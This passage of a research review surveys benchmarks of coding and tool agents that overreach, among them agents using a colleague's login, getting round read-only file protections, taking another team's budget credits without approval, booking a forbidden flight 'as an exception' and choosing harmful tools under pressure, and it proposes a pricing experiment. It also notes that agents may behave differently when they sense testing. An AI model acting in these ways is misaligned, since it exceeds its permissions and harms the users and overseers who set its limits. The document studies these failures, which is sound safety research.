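The effect appears with all three models, but its size is uncertain. The 17.1 percent is 13 of 76 runs, on scenarios the researchers had picked by hand. When they repeated the MiniMax runs without the statement, the rate was 6.6 percent instead of 21.1. In the 500 scenarios, which also varied the wording, the files and the number of distractions, an explicit boundary lowered GLM-4.6's rate by only 2.6 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in their own test.

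The rate of overreach also differed greatly between agent products. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overreached in 27.7 percent of runs in Claude Code and 1.1 percent in OpenHands. Qu and colleagues attribute the lower rate to OpenHands asking before it continues.

*SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a second benchmark from several of the same researchers, reversed that ranking. Overeager behaviour occurred in 19.51 percent of its 10,000 runs, and the rate ranged from 4.80 to 57.20 percent across 20 combinations of agent and model. OpenHands had the highest average rate of the four agents, and its rate with Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 42.8 percent.

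The two benchmarks measure different things. SNARE runs more of the kinds of scenario that have already triggered overreach, and adds one or two small nudges to the prompt or the files. It also counts any file the agent adds or deletes without being asked, even if nobody had listed that change as forbidden. Its rates measure how often the method can provoke overreach, not how often overreach happens in ordinary work. A cost experiment should use the same scenarios and scoring at every price. Choosing scenarios as SNARE does would mean running different ones at each price, which could hide the effect of price or create a false one.

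People also disagree about what counts as overreach. Two annotators reviewed 50 runs from OverEager-Bench. The program had flagged 25 of them, but the annotators' combined verdict upheld only 19. The annotators thought some of the disputed actions seemed defensible in context, even though they were on the forbidden list.

Both benchmarks use invented projects. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) started instead from 100 real coding sessions. They cut each session off partway through and had a second model continue it for up to three exchanges, writing both the user's messages and the results of the agent's tool calls. They tested Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro in three situations, running 900 audits.

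| Situation | What counts as overreach | Range across the three models |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's login fails and a colleague's is in a nearby file | Using the colleague's login | 1–6% |
| The user only asks questions | Changing files | 6–31% |
| The agent needs to edit a file that is read-only | Getting around the protection | 87–94% |

The figure for the colleague's login is low partly because some agents never came across it. An agent might also take the read-only error for a fault to repair, which partly explains the high figure for that file. Lim and Neo therefore repeated the read-only file audits with a written project rule against editing read-only files or changing their permissions. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro then stopped getting around the protection entirely, while Kimi K3 still did so in 13 percent of audits.

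Getting around a locked file can take more steps than reporting the problem. In one run, Kimi K3 tried six methods. Charging for each tool call would have given the agent a reason to stop and ask, but none of these three studies charged agents for their actions.

### Changing what a shortcut achieves

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues came closer to testing whether agents weigh such actions by changing what a shortcut could achieve. In their full experiment, ten models did seven tasks in eight versions, three times each, for a total of 1,680 runs. The models took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1 percent. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, and the other eight models took it in 2.2 percent of their runs. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it.

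The 5.1 percent figure combines very different conditions, including two in which the rules allowed the shortcut. The published differences between versions imply the following counts for four of the conditions.

| Shortcut | Permitted route | Runs with the shortcut, out of 210 |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden, useful | Open | 4 |
| Forbidden, useful | Blocked | 37 |
| Permitted, useful | Open | 17 |
| Permitted, useless | Open | 1 |

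The 7.6-point drop mentioned earlier is small only because models rarely took the permitted shortcut. Making the shortcut useless cut the number of runs that used it from 17 to one. But because the rules allowed the shortcut in both versions, the comparison can't show whether usefulness has the same influence on actions the user has forbidden.

Blocking the permitted route raised the use of forbidden shortcuts by 15.7 percentage points. In the cloud-budget task, for example, GLM-5.1 first cut spending by legitimate means and was still 500 credits short. It then took the credits from another team without the required approval and wrote that the finance department would reconcile the transfer later. GPT-5.5 faced the same shortage, reported it and left the task unfinished.

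The researchers used other models to review the 86 shortcut cases, and the review confirmed a shortcut aimed at the task in 83. In 74 of those 83, the model had tried the official route first. This pattern is more consistent with an agent looking for a way to finish the task than with a fixed routine of breaking rules.

When the permitted route is blocked, the agent needs the shortcut to complete the task, so the shortcut is no longer an extra action. The result shows that some models will break a rule to finish their work, but not why an agent would reformat a file or delete a backup when the task didn't require it.

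Both comparisons change the benefit of the shortcut but not its cost. If the agent weighs its actions, adding a price should also reduce shortcuts. An agent can discover that a shortcut is useless by reading the project's files, but a stated price may have little effect, as happened with some models in the experiments on optional tool calls.

Reminders about permission can also change what models do, even when costs and benefits stay the same. In a small follow-up, the researchers blocked the permitted route again and ran the two Gemini models on the three tasks with the most shortcuts. The models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. A reminder of the policy, a statement of the specific boundary in the prompt, and an approved way to report the problem each reduced this to four of 18.

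### When scarcity makes overreach more attractive

A cost on actions should discourage out-of-scope extras, which add actions to the permitted work. But it can encourage out-of-scope shortcuts, which replace several permitted actions with fewer forbidden ones.

Suppose finishing a task is worth $V$ points and each action costs $p$. The permitted route takes $n_P$ actions and the forbidden shortcut takes $n_F$. Let $m$ be the number of points the agent would give up to avoid breaking the rule. The permitted route gains $V - pn_P$ and the shortcut gains $V - pn_F - m$, so the agent prefers the shortcut to the permitted route when

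$$p\,(n_P - n_F) > m.$$

If the task is worth 100 points, the permitted route takes 12 actions, the shortcut takes two, and $m$ is 30, the agent should behave as follows.

| Price per action | Gain from permitted route | Gain from shortcut | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88 | 68 | Permitted route |
| 5 | 40 | 60 | Shortcut |
| 20 | −140 | 30 | Shortcut |
| 40 | −380 | −10 | Stop |

The agent switches to the shortcut when the price passes 3 and gives up when it passes 35, so overreach rises and then falls as the price increases. Between prices of 1 and 5, the agent's total actions drop from 12 to 2. A researcher who counted only actions would conclude that the agent was sensibly saving resources and miss that it had started breaking the rule.

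A cap can have the same effect, because an agent allowed only ten actions can't finish by the permitted route but can still take the shortcut. An agent that would never break the rule does the permitted work at prices up to about 8 and stops above that.

*Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (Jiang and Tang, 2026) lists limited steps, time and money among the conditions that could push agents into this choice. In one of its scenarios, an agent had to get a traveller to Tokyo by nine in the morning without booking a flight. The agent found that the fastest train would arrive five hours late and booked a flight "as an exception".

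Across the tasks, GPT-4o followed an average of 71.1 percent of the applicable rules under low pressure and 54.5 percent under high pressure. Its success rate rose from 60.9 to 69.0 percent, as expected if breaking rules helped it finish. Gemini 2.5 Pro also followed fewer rules under pressure, but its success rate fell from 66.3 to 58.5 percent, so breaking rules did not always help. The high-pressure tasks combined urgent messages with goals that conflicted with the rules, and some had no permitted solution at all. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of a smaller step or money budget from these other pressures.

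*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tested operational pressure on a larger scale. It gave 12 models simulated tools for tasks in cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and self-replication. Each task had a safe tool and a harmful one that would achieve the same result. The instructions described the consequences of the harmful tool and warned against using it. The safe tool always returned an error, which the system attributed to a fault outside the agent's control.

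The researchers then sent up to 12 increasingly severe messages about one kind of pressure, such as a deadline, financial losses or scarce resources. The resource messages began with cheap tool calls and ample computing power and ended with only one call left. On average, models used the harmful tool in 18.6 percent of tasks before any pressure message and 46.9 percent by the end. Under pressure, individual models' rates ranged from 10.5 percent for OpenAI's o3 to 79.0 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

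This increase probably overstates the effect of the messages. A model had up to 12 turns before the first message and up to 12 more after each one. A run counted as harmful if the model used the forbidden tool at any point, so models in runs with pressure had up to 13 times as many opportunities to use it. They also saw the safe tool fail repeatedly. A fairer comparison would use equally long runs with neutral messages.

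The messages seemed to matter, since for some models more than 90 percent of the harmful calls came immediately after a message. But each message also restarted a task that the model had abandoned or run out of turns to finish, so the restart may explain part of this pattern.

PropensityBench is also weak evidence about scarcity of actions specifically. All six kinds of pressure raised the rate, including threats to replace the agent and promises of more authority. The resource messages mentioned the cost of tools together with shortages of memory, computing power and bandwidth. And because the safe tool never worked, agents had a reason to avoid it besides saving calls. In Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues' experiment, blocking the permitted route had a large effect, but stressing that success was critical had none. The failing tool may therefore explain much of the PropensityBench result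 too.

Another of its results suggests that models don't judge such actions only by their consequences. Giving the harmful tool a harmless-sounding name raised average use under pressure from 46.9 to 64.2 percent. The tool did the same thing and the instructions still contained the warning, so the consequences of using it hadn't changed.

Agents also break rules when nobody pressures them to. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026) tested eight models in simulated economies. The models broke rules in 10.1 to 29.5 percent of cases in which neither a user nor another character asked them to. GPT-5.4 did so about as often without such a request (11.4 percent) as when the user made one (11.3 percent).

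### The missing experiment

No published study appears to put a stated price on out-of-scope actions and measure whether agents take fewer of them. Research on such actions is recent. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a July 2026 survey, lists only one paper in its category for measuring unrequested actions. That paper, by Qu and colleagues, did not vary costs.

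*Over-Defense in Coding Agents Begins at Silent Forks* (2026) counts unnecessarily cautious actions, such as rerunning a test that has already passed or running tests outside the requested scope. In some tasks, the instructions specify how much checking to do, such as running one named test once. In others, the agent must infer a suitable amount. The study calls this amount a budget, but it is an instruction, so an agent that does less checking may be obeying the user rather than saving resources.

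In an experiment on price, each project could assign the agent a short repair that it can complete by permitted means. The project would also offer two changes that the user had not authorised. One would alter a shared configuration file and raise the agent's score by 6 points, because the tests would run faster. The other would reformat a second file and would not affect the score. Notes in the project would explain what each change does, so the agent could tell them apart.

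The message should set the same charge for every file the agent changes, including the file it has to repair. "Unauthorised changes cost 5 points" would reveal to the agent which changes are unauthorised, and the Gemini follow-up suggests that a reminder like this can reduce overreach on its own. If the repair is worth 100 points, it remains worthwhile at every charge tested. The charge should apply to each file rather than each command, since a single command can delete a whole folder.

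The experiment would have seven conditions: no message, a placebo, and stated prices of 0, 2, 5, 10 and 20 points per file. The charges would come off the final score, with no limit on the number of changes, so a limited budget could not cause a fall in that number. After each run, the researcher would ask the agent what a change had cost.

The placebo used by Nabi and colleagues would be unsuitable here because it mentioned automated evaluations. A sign that it is being tested may make an agent more careful about permission, which could reduce overreach in the placebo runs and hide a real effect of price. A sentence of the same length about the project's history would be safer.

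| Possible explanation | Useless change | Change worth 6 points |
|---|---|---|
| Agent weighs only its score | Stops at any price above 0 | Continues at 5, stops at 10 |
| Agent acts out of habit | Same rate at every price | Same rate at every price |
| Any mention of cost makes the agent cautious | Falls even at a price of 0 | Falls even at a price of 0 |
| Agent respects the limits of its permission | Never makes it | Never makes it |

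An agent might also treat a price as permission to change any file if it pays. In that case, overreach should be higher with a stated price of 0 than with the placebo. An agent that misreads the task might think reformatting is part of the job and keep doing it until the charge exceeds the value it places on a tidy project. To detect this, the researcher could state the authorised scope in half of the runs. If agents in those runs don't make the useless change at any price, misunderstanding explains the change better than habit does.

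An agent that clearly weighs its extra actions could still be unsafe. If it makes the useful change at a price of 5 but not at 10, it could overreach again whenever the gain was large enough. The best result for the user is an agent that makes neither change at any price, even though researchers could not tell from its flat curve how it weighs costs.

Further runs could test whether scarcity encourages shortcuts. The researcher would add a forbidden shortcut, charge for every action, and vary the length of the permitted route between two and 12 actions. If agents weigh the shortcut against the permitted route, higher prices should lead to more shortcuts when the permitted route is long but not when it is short. The researcher would need to count shortcuts separately from extra actions, since one could rise while the other falls, leaving the total unchanged.

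### How many runs it would take

Because out-of-scope actions are rare, even a large relative fall is a small number of runs. To detect a fall from a rate of $p_1$ to a rate of $p_2$, the number of runs needed at each price is approximately

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2},$$

where $\bar p$ is the average of the two rates. With this many runs, the experiment has an 80 percent chance of detecting the fall, and a 5 percent chance of reporting a difference if there is none.

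| Starting rate | Rate to detect | Runs per price |
|---|---|---|
| 17% | 8.5% | about 240 |
| 17% | 12.75% | about 1,100 |
| 5.1% | 2.55% | about 890 |
| 2% | 1% | about 2,300 |

The 17 percent is roughly the rate in Qu and colleagues' hand-picked scenarios without a scope statement. The 5.1 percent is the overall shortcut rate in Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues' experiment, and the 2 percent is close to the rate there when the rules clearly forbade the shortcut and the permitted route was open.

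Testing one model under seven conditions would take 1,680 runs if the starting rate were 17 percent, or 6,230 if it were 5.1 percent. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues estimate that repeating their own 1,680 runs would cost about $300. At the same cost per run, 6,230 runs would cost about $1,100.

These figures assume that the runs are independent, but repeated runs of one scenario tend to give similar results, so running ten scenarios 24 times each would be much less informative than running 240 different ones. Using the same scenarios at every price would help, because the researcher could compare each scenario's results across prices. Testing the effect of the scope statement at each price would need even more runs.

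A finding of no price effect in the smallest version of the experiment would also be hard to interpret. If an agent took out-of-scope actions in 17 percent of runs at both a low and a high price, with 240 runs at each, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference would be about plus or minus 7 percentage points. The higher price could therefore have prevented two in every five out-of-scope actions without the experiment detecting it.
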